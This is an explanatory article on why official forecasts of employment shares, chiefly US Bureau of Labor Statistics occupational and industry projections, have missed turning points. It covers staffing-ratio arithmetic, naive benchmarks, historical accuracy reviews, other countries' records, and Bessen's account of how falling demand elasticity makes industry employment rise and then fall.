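# Why forecasts of employment shares have missed turning points

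## What is an employment share, and when has a forecast of one missed a turning point?

An employment share is the percentage of all workers, or of all jobs, in one part of the economy. If a country has 100 million jobs and 8 million of them are in factories, manufacturing has an employment share of 8 percent. Economists use these shares to track slow changes in the work people do, and governments try to forecast them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts jobs and measures wages, has the longest-running forecasting effort of this kind and has published numerical projections for occupations since 1960. Its latest *Employment Projections* (2026) covers 2025 to 2035. Students, career counsellors and state agencies use these projections to judge which jobs will be in demand.

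Forecasts of employment shares have often had the broad directions right. They have done much worse at predicting turning points, when a rising share starts to fall or a falling one starts to rise.

### Industries, occupations and the size of the whole

Statisticians sort jobs by industry and by occupation. An industry is a group of employers that produce similar things, and a sector is a broader group of the same kind, such as manufacturing or health care. The American system divides broad sectors into narrower industries (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2021). An occupation is a group of workers who do similar work, classified by "the nature of the work performed" (Census Bureau, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry and Occupation*). An accountant on a hospital's payroll therefore counts under health care by industry and under accounting by occupation. If the hospital outsources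 its accounting to an accounting firm that hires the same person, health care loses a job but the number of accountants stays the same.

A group's share of employment can also fall while its number of jobs rises. Suppose a town has 1,000 jobs, 200 of them in factories, and twenty years later has 1,500 jobs, 240 of them in factories. Factory jobs have grown by a fifth, but their share has fallen from 20 percent to 16 percent. A group's share falls whenever the group grows more slowly than total employment, so in a growing economy the share peaks before the number of jobs does, if that number peaks at all.

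Manufacturing's share of American jobs fell between 2014 and 2024, even though manufacturing employment grew. Manufacturing had 8.6 percent of wage and salary jobs in 2014, according to *Health care and social assistance to have largest share of total employment* (2015). In 2024 it had 12.8 million of 158.6 million jobs, or about 8.1 percent, based on figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Projections Evaluation*.

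### How industry shares and staffing ratios make an occupation's share

Most official projections of occupations rest on a piece of arithmetic that is true by definition. The percentage of an industry's workers who belong to a given occupation is the staffing ratio. In 2019, for instance, flight attendants made up 25.8 percent of workers in scheduled air transport and pilots, copilots and flight engineers 16.1 percent, as Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, reports. Multiply each industry's share of all jobs by the occupation's staffing ratio there, add up the results, and the total is the occupation's share of all jobs:

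occupation's share = (share of industry 1 × staffing ratio in industry 1) + (share of industry 2 × staffing ratio in industry 2) + …

In a hypothetical economy with two industries, manufacturing has 60 percent of the jobs and finance has 40 percent. Clerks are 10 percent of the workers in manufacturing and 30 percent in finance, so their share of all jobs is 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 30 = 18 percent. Ten years later, each industry has half the jobs. If the proportion of clerks in each industry had stayed the same, their share of all jobs would have risen to 5 + 15 = 20 percent, because employment moved towards the industry that uses more of them. But if office machines had meanwhile cut the proportion to 8 percent in manufacturing and 24 percent in finance, the share would be 4 + 12 = 16 percent. The shift between industries would have added two points, and the fall in the proportion of clerks within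 each industry would have subtracted four.

A forecaster who held the ratios fixed would have predicted a rise when there was a fall. BLS adjusts the ratios instead. *Understanding industry staffing patterns* (Sommers, 2011) describes how BLS economists study past ratios, new technology, outsourcing and business practice, and then multiply each current ratio by a "change factor" they choose. The change factor in the example is 0.8, which Sommers classes as only a "moderate decrease". So a moderate error in one judgement can be enough to predict the wrong direction for an occupation.

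Sommers found that these judgements shifted about 4.5 million jobs between occupations in the projections for 2008 to 2018, equal to nearly 30 percent of projected employment growth. Managers were projected to gain 454,000 jobs, compared with about 800,000 if the ratios had been held fixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections*, a chapter of the agency's handbook of methods, points out that the ratios within an industry must sum to 100 percent, so a factor that lowers one occupation's ratio raises the others unless an analyst steps in.

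### Extrapolation, projection and conditional forecast

An extrapolation continues a past trend without explaining why the trend exists, which is convenient but also a weakness. Sommers describes a case where BLS analysts had reason to distrust an extrapolation. Equipment operators were a fast-growing part of the logging workforce, but that growth was unlikely to last once the machinery matured.

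A conditional forecast has the form "if this holds, that will follow". A projection is a conditional forecast whose conditions the forecaster fixes beforehand, often as a neutral baseline, without claiming that they will come about. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lists its assumptions in the description of its projections programme. They include roughly full employment in the target year, no major new wars, no pandemics, no important change in the law, and technological change at about its past pace. A projection may well include extrapolations. For example, BLS extrapolates the proportion of self-employed workers in each industry from its past course, then uses the result in a projection that also depends on many other inputs.

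The distinction affects whether a wrong figure counts against the projection. BLS declined to evaluate its projections for 2010 to 2020 because the COVID-19 pandemic had distorted the data for the final year, which seems fair, since it was not expected to forecast a pandemic. Errors caused by technology are harder to judge. BLS warns that its methods suit gradual structural change and are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before. But in the example, the clerks' share fell because their staffing ratios fell by about 2 percent a year, which could easily be the ordinary pace of change. A turn like that breaks none of the published assumptions, so missing it is a fault in the projection.

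### Four ways to get a turning point wrong

A turning point is when a share changes from rising to falling, or from falling to rising. A share that goes from 10 percent to 14, then 16, then 17 has not turned, because it is still rising, only more slowly. A dip in one recession year doesn't count either if the share recovers with the economy.

The plainest failure is to miss the turn: the forecaster expects the old direction to continue, and it reverses. Mining is a recent American case. A straight line through the previous ten years of employment pointed to 1,128,000 jobs in 2024. BLS was more cautious and projected 924,000, a slight increase on 2014. The actual figure, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics evaluation, was 586,000. The number of telemarketers went a similar way. In 2010 BLS projected growth of 7 percent over the decade, and the number fell by almost half, as Atalay recounts.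 (Had telemarketing already been shrinking in 2010, the error would be of another kind, the prediction of a recovery that never came.)

A forecaster can also foresee a turning point but get its date wrong. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) lists as one source of error the automation that BLS had expected between 1988 and 2000. It did not arrive in many occupations, so these employed more people than projected. In 2000, it was impossible to tell whether BLS had predicted the automation too early or whether it would never come. A prediction of decline with no date is nearly worthless as a forecast, because its failure can always be explained by saying it was early.

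Some forecasts get the direction right but the speed wrong. BLS projected that transportation and warehousing would grow to 4.8 million jobs by 2024, but it grew to 6.7 million. The sector's projected share of non-farm wage and salary jobs was 3.2 percent, and its actual share was 4.2 percent. Errors like this can be very large even when there is no turning point.

The last failure is to predict a turn that does not come. The ten-year trend line for federal government employment reached 2.9 million jobs in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead projected a fall to 2.3 million, and employment rose to 3.0 million. The Bureau had made the same mistake in its projections for 2012 to 2022, but that period overlaps with 2014 to 2024 by eight years, so the two errors are hardly separate.

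A forecast can miss a turning point in the number of jobs but not in the employment share. In *Industry employment and output projections to 2024* (2015), BLS expected manufacturing jobs to keep falling, as they had over the previous ten years, but they rose. BLS also projected that manufacturing's share of employment would fall from 8.6 percent to 7.6 percent. The share did fall, but only to about 8.1 percent.

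### Naive benchmarks and the dissimilarity index

To know whether a forecast is good, one needs something to compare it with, and BLS has no real competitor. Stekler and Thomas therefore set its projections against naive benchmarks, simple rules that anyone could have applied with the data of the time. One rule is that every share stays as it was in the base year. The other is that every share changes by as much as it did over the previous period of the same length. With 1988 as the base year and 2000 as the target, the second rule reads:

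share in 2000 = share in 1988 + (share in 1988 − share in 1976)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since adopted its own benchmarks. Its *Methods of Projections Evaluation* prescribes constant shares for occupations and, for industries, a straight line fitted to ten years of employment.

The usual measure of distance between a forecast and the outcome is the dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between forecast and actual shares in each category. The sum is halved because it counts every misplaced job twice, once in the category with too many jobs and once in the category with too few. An index of 0 means a perfect match, and an index of 3 means that 3 percent of jobs would have to change category for the forecast to fit.

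Here are the employment shares of three categories in an invented economy, in percent of all jobs. The trend forecast uses the second naive rule, which assumes that each share repeats its last ten-year change.

| | Ten years before | Base year | Trend forecast | Actual | Error of trend forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 34 | 30 | 26 | 27 | 1 | 3 |
| Shops | 18 | 20 | 22 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
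| Other services | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of errors | | | | | 6 | 8 |
| Dissimilarity index | | | | | 3 | 4 |

The trend forecast has a smaller error than the rule of no change, 3 against 4, and it gets the direction right in two of the three categories. But it misses the only turning point in the table, in shops, where the rule of no change is closer.

Neither naive rule can predict a turning point, since one holds shares constant and the other keeps them moving in the same direction. They are therefore weak benchmarks for testing whether a forecaster can. A forecaster can beat both by estimating slightly more accurately how fast shares will change in the categories that continue their trends.

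### Why the average can look good

The dissimilarity index gives more weight to larger groups, and many turning points happen in small ones. The mining projection was 58 percent too high, a serious error for anyone who chose a mining career because of it. But it put mining at 0.62 percent of jobs when the actual share was 0.37 percent, so it added only about an eighth of a point to the index for the whole economy.

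The date at which a forecast is checked can also hide a missed turn. If a share rises from 20 percent to 22 percent in five years and is back at 20 percent after ten, a ten-year forecast of no change has an error of zero even though it missed the turn. A share also moves little near its peak, so a forecast can miss the turn and still be close for years. The large errors come in the following decade, when the forecaster has a new base year and perhaps a new trend.

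Errors can also cancel. The BLS projection of the American labour force in 2000 was off by only 0.2 million people in 140.9 million. Stekler and Thomas found that the Census Bureau had underestimated the population while BLS had overestimated the share of it in the labour force. With the true population, the BLS participation rates would have given a figure 3.8 million too high. An occupation's share is a sum over many industries, so errors in forecasting it have many chances to cancel in the same way.

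BLS advises readers of its newest projections to look at the direction and relative size of changes more than at exact values. This is sound advice for most groups in most decades, but a forecast that misses a turning point gets the direction wrong. A high score for direction also doesn't show whether a forecaster can predict turning points. If eighteen of twenty occupations continue their trends and two turn, a forecaster who extends every trend gets eighteen directions right, or 90 percent, and catches neither turn. Another forecaster who predicts four turns, the two real ones and two that never happen, also gets eighteen right. To tell them apart, one has to count the real turns and the false ones that each predicted.

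## How accurate have official occupational projections been?

For decades, BLS economists have compared their old projections with what happened, so the agency's successes and failures are on record from 1960 onwards. The longest review is *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal 1999), by Neal Rosenthal, then the associate commissioner in charge of the projections. It covers five rounds, the earliest for 1960 to 1970 and the latest for 1984 to 1995. Rosenthal concluded that the projections had captured most of the broad trends in employment but had not become more accurate over time.

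### Better data, no better projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) changed its method considerably in those years. In the early 1960s, analysts projected each occupation separately, usually by extending its past employment trend or tying it to population growth. From 1966, BLS combined industry employment with staffing ratios, which it took mainly from the census and so could update only every ten years. In 1980 it switched to a large survey of employers for staffing data. BLS describes its basic method as largely unchanged since the late 1970s, so the accuracy of the later rounds is relevant to the projections it publishes today.

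For broad groups, such as clerical or service workers, Rosenthal found that the earliest round was the most accurate and the rounds for 1980–90 and 1984–95 the least. BLS got the direction right for every group in every round, but Rosenthal calls this "no major feat", since every group except farming, forestry and fishing was growing. A group's share can also fall while its employment grows. In the round for 1980–90, BLS projected that employment of production workers, machine operators and labourers would grow by 18 percent, about as fast as total employment. It grew by 1 percent while total employment grew by 20 percent, so BLS was right that the number of these jobs would rise but missed a fall of about a sixth in their share.

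Single occupations are a harder test. Rosenthal had results for four rounds:

| Round | Occupations projected | Compared with outcome | Average error (%) | Right direction | Wrong direction | Expected to grow, but shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 162 | 76 | 20.8 | 64 (84%) | 12 | 11 |
| 1970–80 | 160 | 64 | 22.4 | 50 (78%) | 14 | 12 |
| 1980–90 | 687 | 132 | 21.1 | 107 (81%) | 25 | 24 |
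| 1984–95 | 500 | 348 | 24.0 | 252 (72%) | 96 | 80 |

The average error, meaning the percentage gap between projected and actual employment in either direction, barely changed in thirty years. It was slightly higher for 1984–95, but that may only be because Rosenthal could check many more occupations in that round (in the others, changed definitions had ruled most of them out). The error varied much more with the size of the occupation than with the date of the projection. In 1984–95 it averaged 12.2 percent for occupations with at least 500,000 workers and 29.0 percent for those with fewer than 100,000.

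### The reluctance to project declines

When BLS got the direction wrong, it had usually projected growth for an occupation that shrank. This was true of 127 of the 147 occupations that moved against the projection in the four rounds.

BLS missed most of the occupational declines in its 1984–95 projections. It projected a fall in only 39 of about 500 occupations. Employment rose in 16 of those 39, and 80 other occupations shrank, so BLS foresaw at most 23 of 103 declines. It was right about the direction of change in 252 of the 348 cases, and predicting growth for every occupation would have been right in at least 245.

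Some of these errors are smaller than they look. Of the 11 occupations that shrank unexpectedly in 1960–75, BLS had projected growth of less than 10 percent for six, and seven had fewer than 50,000 workers, so survey errors could account for part of the result. In the next two rounds, about half of the occupations in question had grown for most of the decade according to a different data series. The 80 cases from 1984–95 are not all missed turning points, because Rosenthal counted falls in the number of jobs without checking whether the number had already been falling before 1984.

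Rosenthal wrote that there had seemed to be "a reluctance to project employment declines", which the arithmetic of the method helps to explain. BLS projected that total employment would grow by 15 percent for 1984–95. If an occupation's staffing ratios stayed the same and its industries grew as fast as the total, its projected employment would also grow by 15 percent. To project a decline in such an occupation, an analyst had to cut its staffing ratios by more than 13 percent and defend the cut.

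John Bishop and Shani Carter of Cornell University argue in *The Deskilling vs Upskilling Debate* (1990) that the bias arose because BLS analysts kept staffing ratios fixed unless they had evidence of a change, and felt that forecasting a big change was "going out on a limb". Veneri (1997), who reviewed the 1984–95 projections for BLS's own journal, also linked some of the most glaring errors to conservative growth rates. She found that misjudged staffing caused more error than misjudged industry employment.

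Still, BLS had some reason to be cautious about projecting declines. At least 41 percent of the declines it did project for 1984–95 were wrong, compared with about a quarter of the projected increases. In the 1980–90 round, for example, BLS projected that the number of college teachers would fall, because the population aged 18 to 24 was shrinking and the Department of Education expected enrolment to shrink with it. But colleges recruited more older students, a larger proportion of young people enrolled, and the number of teachers rose. The analysts had identified a real downward pressure on the number of teachers but had not foreseen how colleges and students would respond.

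The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) changed its procedures after its evaluations exposed the bias. It projected that 125 occupations would decline over 1996–2006, more than three times as many as for 1984–95. Rosenthal wrote in 1999 that time would tell whether the change made the projections more accurate, but BLS left occupations out of its evaluation of the projections for 2006, 2008 and 2010 because the official categories had changed.

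Later rounds suggest that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has remained cautious. According to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024, the agency projected a decline in two of 22 broad occupational groups, and employment fell in four. BLS also still says that it adjusts its projections for new technology "conservatively, where there is convincing evidence for a change", because, it argues, technology has usually changed occupations gradually.

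### The projections of 1981

Projections that use fixed staffing ratios miss declines, and they also underestimate growth in expanding occupations. In August 1981 BLS projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would account for 28 percent of employment growth between 1978 and 1990. Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, calculated that these jobs accounted for 52 percent of the growth up to 1989. Machine operators, labourers, farm labourers and service workers supplied 9 percent of the growth, compared with the 34 percent BLS had expected. The largest error was for managers, whose number BLS projected would grow by about 20 percent. It grew by 57 percent, a difference of 3.4 million jobs. BLS also projected that the number of machine operators would rise by 14 percent, but it fell by 10 percent.

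These figures come from a household survey, in which people describe their own jobs. In the survey of employers, the error for professional and technical jobs taken together disappears, but the errors for managers and for lower-skilled work remain.

In the 1980s, the scholars Henry Levin and Russell Rumberger used the BLS projections to argue that most new jobs would require little schooling. BLS had also projected, in the late 1970s, a large and growing surplus of college graduates. Instead, employers bid up graduates' pay over the next decade, and the gap between the wages of recent college and high-school graduates widened by 23 to 26 percentage points. The gap had narrowed during the 1970s, so BLS was projecting a growing surplus just as the surplus was ending.

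Bishop and Carter then asked how a mechanical rule would have done with the data available in 1981. They took each group's share of employment in 1972 and 1980 and assumed that it would go on changing at the same percentage rate. With s for the share and ln for the natural logarithm, this is

ln s(1989) = ln s(1980) + 9 × [ln s(1980) − ln s(1972)] ÷ 8

A share that rose from 10 to 12 percent between 1972 and 1980 would reach about 14.7 percent in 1989. Shares forecast this way do not add up to 100 percent, so the last step is to scale them all by the same factor. Bishop and Carter used logarithms because a straight-line trend eventually gives a shrinking occupation a negative number of workers.

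The average error of this rule across 12 groups was 6.5 percent of base-year employment, half that of the BLS projections, which was about 13 percent. But the rule had an advantage because it started from 1980, while BLS started from 1978. It is fairer to compare each forecast with the assumption that all groups grow equally fast from that forecast's starting year. The logarithmic rule was still more accurate by this measure, but by a smaller margin. It reduced the error of that assumption by 52 percent, and BLS reduced it by 37 percent.

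The rule's success was also partly luck. The economy was weak in 1980, and in a recession blue-collar jobs disappear faster than office jobs, so the rule exaggerated the trend towards professional work. The exaggerated trend happened to be closer to what occurred in the 1980s. When Bishop and Carter corrected for unemployment, which should have improved the forecast, the average error rose to 8.4 percent.

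For its projections of the 1970s, BLS extended the trend in staffing ratios between the 1950 and 1960 censuses, then adjusted the result by judgement. The average error was 4.4 percent for 1966–75, which was 59 percent lower than the error from assuming that all groups grew at the same rate. For 1970–80 it was 6.8 percent, or 45 percent lower than under the same assumption. In 1981, BLS had only one wave of the new employer survey for most industries, so it had no trend to extend and mostly held the ratios constant.

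The change of method probably explains much, but not all, of the deterioration. Microcomputers and a large trade deficit also made the 1980s harder to forecast. Even in the 1970s, when its method built in trends, BLS projected that employment of managers would grow about 15 percent, and it grew 32 percent.

### Against simple rules

Stekler and Thomas compared projections for 1988–2000, for industries as well as occupations, with both naive benchmarks, constant shares and continued change. BLS compared its 2008–18 and 2014–24 occupational projections with constant shares only. It publishes the sum of the errors, and the table below shows half that sum, which is the dissimilarity index.

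| Period | Categories | BLS | Constant shares | Continued change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | 12 industry sectors | 3.75 | 6.03 | 3.60 |
| 1988–2000 | 174 industries | 6.89 | 10.38 | 8.09 |
| 1988–2000 | 9 occupational groups | 2.12 | 3.12 | 4.53 |
| 1988–2000 | 338 occupations | 7.64 | 8.43 | – |
| 2008–18 | 22 occupational groups | 4.05 | 4.70 | – |
| 2008–18 | single occupations | 7.35 | 7.90 | – |
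| 2014–24 | 22 occupational groups | 4.80 | 5.75 | – |
| 2014–24 | single occupations | 9.80 | 10.55 | – |

BLS's industry projections were hardly more accurate than extending past trends. Trend extrapolation was slightly more accurate for the 12 broad sectors, and it correctly identified 13 of the 20 fastest-growing industries, against 12 for BLS. Stekler and Thomas also ranked all 174 industries by projected growth. The BLS and trend rankings both had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They suspect that BLS had largely been extrapolating. BLS did do better in the finer categories, where it got the direction of change right for 135 industries, against 125 for the trend.

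For occupations, BLS's projections were more accurate than either extending the past trend or assuming no change, and extending the trend did worse than assuming no change. The trend's poor result seems to contradict Bishop and Carter's finding that trends in occupational shares were a good guide to the 1980s. A change in the official occupational definitions may explain the difference. It came in 1983, in the middle of the period whose trend Stekler and Thomas extended, whereas Bishop and Carter used figures that BLS had recast in the new categories.

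The projections for single occupations were not reliable, even though they beat simple rules. The average error across the 338 occupations was 45.2 percent, or 15.0 percent when weighted by occupation size. Only six of the 20 occupations that BLS expected to grow fastest were among the 20 that did. BLS also sorts occupations into six classes, from declining to growing much faster than average. In BLS's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections*, 151 occupations ended up at least two classes away from the projection. Twelve of those either shrank when BLS had expected much faster growth than average or did the reverse.

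According to the evaluation of the 2008–18 projections, BLS was right about whether an occupation would gain or lose jobs 78 percent of the time. But an occupation's share of employment rises only if the occupation grows faster than total employment, and BLS correctly projected which occupations would do so only 52 percent of the time. If that figure covers all occupations, BLS did about as well as a coin toss would have.

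### How much of the change BLS foresaw

Constant shares are a weak benchmark, because the rule forecasts no change and its error in each group is therefore the whole of the change that took place. A forecaster who foresees a tenth of every change, in the right direction, will beat it. The rule is useful for another purpose, though. If its error is the actual change, the difference between it and the BLS error shows how much of the change BLS foresaw, as long as BLS did not badly overshoot. For 2014–24 the results for some of the larger groups are:

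| Occupational group | Actual change in share (points) | BLS error (points) | Change BLS foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 2.11 | 2.17 | none |
| Office and administrative support | 2.07 | 1.44 | 0.63 (30%) |
| Sales | 1.69 | 1.55 | 0.14 (8%) |
| Business and financial operations | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.09 (7%) |
| Production | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.55 (65%) |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.51 (93%) |

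BLS did very well for healthcare practitioners and fairly well for production workers. But the four groups whose shares changed by more than one point account for over 60 percent of all the movement between groups, and BLS foresaw only about a ninth of the change in them. For management it projected a tiny move in the wrong direction. Management had also been the largest miss in 1981. (Some of the apparent change may come from revisions to the underlying surveys, which BLS names as a difficulty in its evaluations.)

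Heppner (2024) similarly concluded in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* that BLS often gets the direction right but has understated the total movement of jobs between occupations by a factor of two to three. BLS had the most difficulty with new technology. It projected 23 percent growth for data scientists, but their employment grew 553 percent.

That example is striking but matters little overall, since a new occupation starts from a small base. Retail sales matters more because it employs so many people. BLS expected retail sales employment to be stable, but it began to fall after 2014. Census figures had indicated a downturn earlier, so an analyst who looked beyond BLS's own survey might have had some warning.

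The projections are still useful to someone choosing a career. Maxim Massenkoff, whose research is featured in The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), found that BLS got the direction right about 70 percent of the time. Over two decades, jobs in the top third of projected growth grew by 57 percent, and jobs in the bottom third grew by 12 percent. Picking from the top of the list would usually have served a student better than picking from the bottom, even though BLS understated many of the differences.

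### Other countries

Other governments have also forecast employment by occupation, mostly to plan schools and training, but their records are shorter. *An overview of occupational forecasting in OECD countries* (Hughes, 1994) compares evaluations from Canada, France and the Netherlands with American ones. For broad groups, the average errors were 7 to 13 percent in Canada, 6 percent in France and 6 to 9 percent in the United States. For finer categories, they were 12 percent in Canada, 10 to 12 percent in France, 23 percent in the Netherlands and 21 or 22 percent in the United States.

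The American record looks better than a quick comparison of these numbers suggests, because BLS forecast 10 to 15 years ahead, while the Dutch forecast covered five years and the French ones four. The number of categories also matters, and Hughes estimated that it explains about half of the increase in error from one forecast to another. The evaluations do not include naive benchmarks, so they do not show whether any of these forecasts were more accurate than a simple extension of past trends.

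In their projections for the 1970s, French and West German forecasters greatly underestimated how much the rise in oil prices during the first oil crisis would restructure their economies. Governments lost confidence in the projections, and some stopped publishing them. The French planning commission left occupational projections out of its plan for 1981–85, and the West German employment institute began to classify work by branch of activity instead of occupation.

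Forecasters who carried on generally still started from the trend. In most of the countries Hughes surveyed, they extended past changes in staffing and then let experts adjust the result. Dutch forecasters had tried to explain occupational change through economic variables, but after an evaluation of their forecasts showed the importance of including a trend, they gave recent trends more weight.

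### Why a trend is hard to beat

Most employment shares move slowly and for reasons that last more than ten years. A forecaster can therefore extend the trend without knowing those reasons, while an analyst who works from causes has to identify them, judge how strong they are and guess how employers will respond. BLS analysts also tended to assume less change than the past would suggest, which gave trend extrapolation an advantage in the 1980s.

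Extrapolating a trend fails when the trend levels off, even if it does not reverse. In 1989 BLS expected the proportion of women aged 35 to 44 who were in the labour force to rise from 75.2 percent to 84.9 percent by 2000. It rose to 77.3 percent, so assuming no change would have been much closer. But enough trends usually stay steady to outweigh a few of these errors.

Turning points are a small minority of cases, so trying to predict them can reduce a forecaster's overall accuracy. Suppose that 50 of 500 occupations will turn in the next decade. A forecaster who catches half of these turns but wrongly predicts a turn for one in ten of the other occupations gets 430 directions right, compared with 450 for one who extends every trend.

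Predicting turns improves the score only if the predictions are right more often than wrong. BLS's projected declines for 1984–95 were not all turns, but they pose a similar problem, and at most 59 percent of them were right. BLS got the direction right for at most seven more occupations than if it had forecast growth in every occupation.

Heppner advises BLS to demand a rigorous justification for any departure from an established trend. This would probably improve the projections' average accuracy, but it would make turns even harder to forecast, since the evidence for a turn is weakest before it happens. Bishop and Carter's own rule missed the slowdown in clerical jobs in the 1980s, as BLS did. Businesses had bought only about 600,000 microcomputers by 1980, so an analyst who expected these machines to hold back clerical employment would have had a plausible argument but almost no data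 to support it.

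## Why does a share of employment rise and then fall?

An industry's share of employment can peak because customers stop buying much more of its product as it gets cheaper, while productivity keeps rising. An occupation's share can peak because employers learn to do the same work with fewer people. Either process can run for years while the share is still growing.

### Demand growth minus productivity growth

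An industry's employment equals its output divided by its labour productivity, which is output per worker. If customers buy 5 percent more each year and each worker produces 3 percent more, the industry needs about 2 percent more workers. For small changes, and leaving imports aside,

employment growth = demand growth − productivity growth

The two terms on the right are linked. In a competitive market, higher productivity lowers the price, and a lower price raises demand. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Demand is elastic if this number is above 1 and inelastic if it is below. If the price falls as fast as productivity rises, then

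employment growth = (elasticity − 1) × productivity growth

Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year. With an elasticity of 1.5, demand grows by 4.5 percent and employment by 1.5 percent, so 100 jobs become about 135 in twenty years. With an elasticity of 0.5, demand grows by only 1.5 percent and employment shrinks by 1.5 percent, so 100 jobs become about 74. Faster productivity growth would speed up the job growth in the first case and the job losses in the second.

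Population growth adds to demand. If the population and total employment both grow by 1 percent a year, the industry's employment grows one percentage point faster than the formula gives, and its share of all jobs grows at the rate the formula gives. The share therefore peaks when the elasticity falls to 1, but the number of jobs in the industry keeps rising until the elasticity falls to two-thirds.

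### Why demand stops responding

James Bessen of Boston University explains the falling elasticity with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value different uses of the same good differently. If stone gets cheaper, builders who already use it pay less, and others start to use it in place of brick or to pave roads. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) ranks all the uses of a good in a distribution by value and assumes that people buy it for every use worth more than the price, so demand is the part of the distribution above that price.

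In an invented example, a household could use up to 100 yards of cloth. The most valuable yard is worth 10 hours of work to the household, and the value falls evenly to 0 at the last yard. A yard's price is the number of hours of work needed to make it.

| Price (hours of work per yard) | Yards bought | Elasticity | Total hours of work needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 9.0 | 90 |
| 7 | 30 | 2.3 | 210 |
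| 5 | 50 | 1.0 | 250 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.4 | 210 |
| 1 | 90 | 0.1 | 90 |

The household buys more cloth each time the price falls, but the work needed to make it rises and then falls. When cloth is expensive, a price cut makes many new uses affordable, but fewer uses remain as the price drops, so later cuts add less. Bessen recounts in the research summary *Automation and jobs* that the average American adult had one set of clothing in the early nineteenth century. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and cheaper cloth went into draperies and upholstery.

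Bessen proves that the elasticity drops from above 1 to below 1 as the price falls if the values follow a uniform, normal, lognormal or exponential distribution. The result does not hold for every demand curve. For example, if the elasticity were 1.5 at every price, employment would grow for as long as productivity did.

### Textiles, steel and cars

To see whether real industries follow this pattern, Bessen assembled up to two centuries of American data on cotton textiles, steel and motor vehicles. The output measures are physical: yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, numbers of cars and trucks. Bessen added net imports and divided by the population to get consumption per person, and divided output by the hours of production workers to get productivity. The next step was to fit a demand curve with a lognormal distribution of values:

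demand per person = γ × [1 − Φ((−ln A − μ) ÷ σ)]

Here A is productivity, γ is the level at which demand is saturated, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ describe the centre and spread of the values. Productivity is the only variable that changes over time. It can stand in for the price because it was closely correlated with the ratio of wages to prices (0.98 for textiles and 0.88 for steel).

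| Industry | Productivity growth per year | Elasticity in first year | Elasticity in last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.9% (1820–1995) | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 2.4% (1860–1982) | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 1.4% (1910–2007) | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In textiles, steel and cars, demand was highly elastic at first and hardly responded to price by the end. Bessen gives the elasticity only for the first and last years, so these figures don't show when it fell below 1. This must have happened at very different times, since *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, also by Bessen, puts the peak in car employment nearly a century after the peak in textile employment. Each industry had more decades of job growth than of job losses. But between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in broadwoven textiles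 and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel.

Trade accounts for some of the losses. The fitted model, which does not correct for imports, reproduces 71 percent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011 and 80 percent of the steel jobs. For textiles after 1995 it reproduces only 35 percent, because clothing factories moved abroad and demand for American cloth fell.

The curves fit closely over long periods, but Bessen estimated each one from the whole series, including the decades of decline. Someone in 1900 would have had only the early part of the textile data and would have had to guess the saturation point. The three industries are also a selected group. Bessen calls them "leading industries" and notes that not all industries grew this way.

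A test on other industries gives the account some support. Bessen compared the share of workers who used a computer with job growth in 227 industries between 1984 and 2007. He expected computers to harm employment more in manufacturing, where two centuries of falling prices had left demand more saturated. Computer use was associated with about 1 percent a year of extra job growth outside manufacturing and a loss of about 3 percent a year within it. When Bessen controlled for fixed differences between industries, both effects were negative, though the one in manufacturing was still clearly worse.

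### Rising incomes and unequal productivity

Economists usually explain the changing shares of whole sectors in one of two other ways, which İşcan (2009) names after the nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel and the economist William Baumol in *Engel and Baumol*. Engel's law is that families spend a smaller proportion of their income on food as they get richer, so agriculture loses workers to sectors whose products richer people want. Baumol argued in 1967 that productivity grows faster in manufacturing than in services, so if people want both in fairly steady proportions, workers have to move into services.

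Suppose 100 workers are split equally between goods and services, each worker produces one unit, and people always want equal amounts of both. If productivity in goods doubles, about 33 workers can make the goods and 67 provide the services. Prices also reflect the difference in productivity growth. *The Farmer, the Blue-collar, and the Monk* (Gray, Grimaud and Le Bris, 2018) compares how long an unskilled French worker had to work to buy the same items a century apart. An electric light bulb took six hours of work in 1912 and at most twelve minutes in 2015, while a man's haircut still took more than an hour.

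Neither Baumol's argument nor Engel's law alone explains why the same industry's share of employment rises and then falls. Bessen points out that productivity in American textiles and steel grew by 3 percent a year in the nineteenth century, faster than the 2.3 to 2.6 percent for grain, yet these industries gained a share of jobs when Baumol's argument implies they should have lost it. Engel's law can explain why people spend a declining part of their income on cloth as a necessity, but in the nineteenth century they bought it as if it were a luxury. Later theorists solved this problem by letting the response of demand to income change as people get richer. Bessen objects that the booms in textiles, steel and cars each began with an invention (the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer process in 1856, Ford's assembly line in 1913), and that prices changed far more than incomes did. Between 1810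 and 2011, real income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold.

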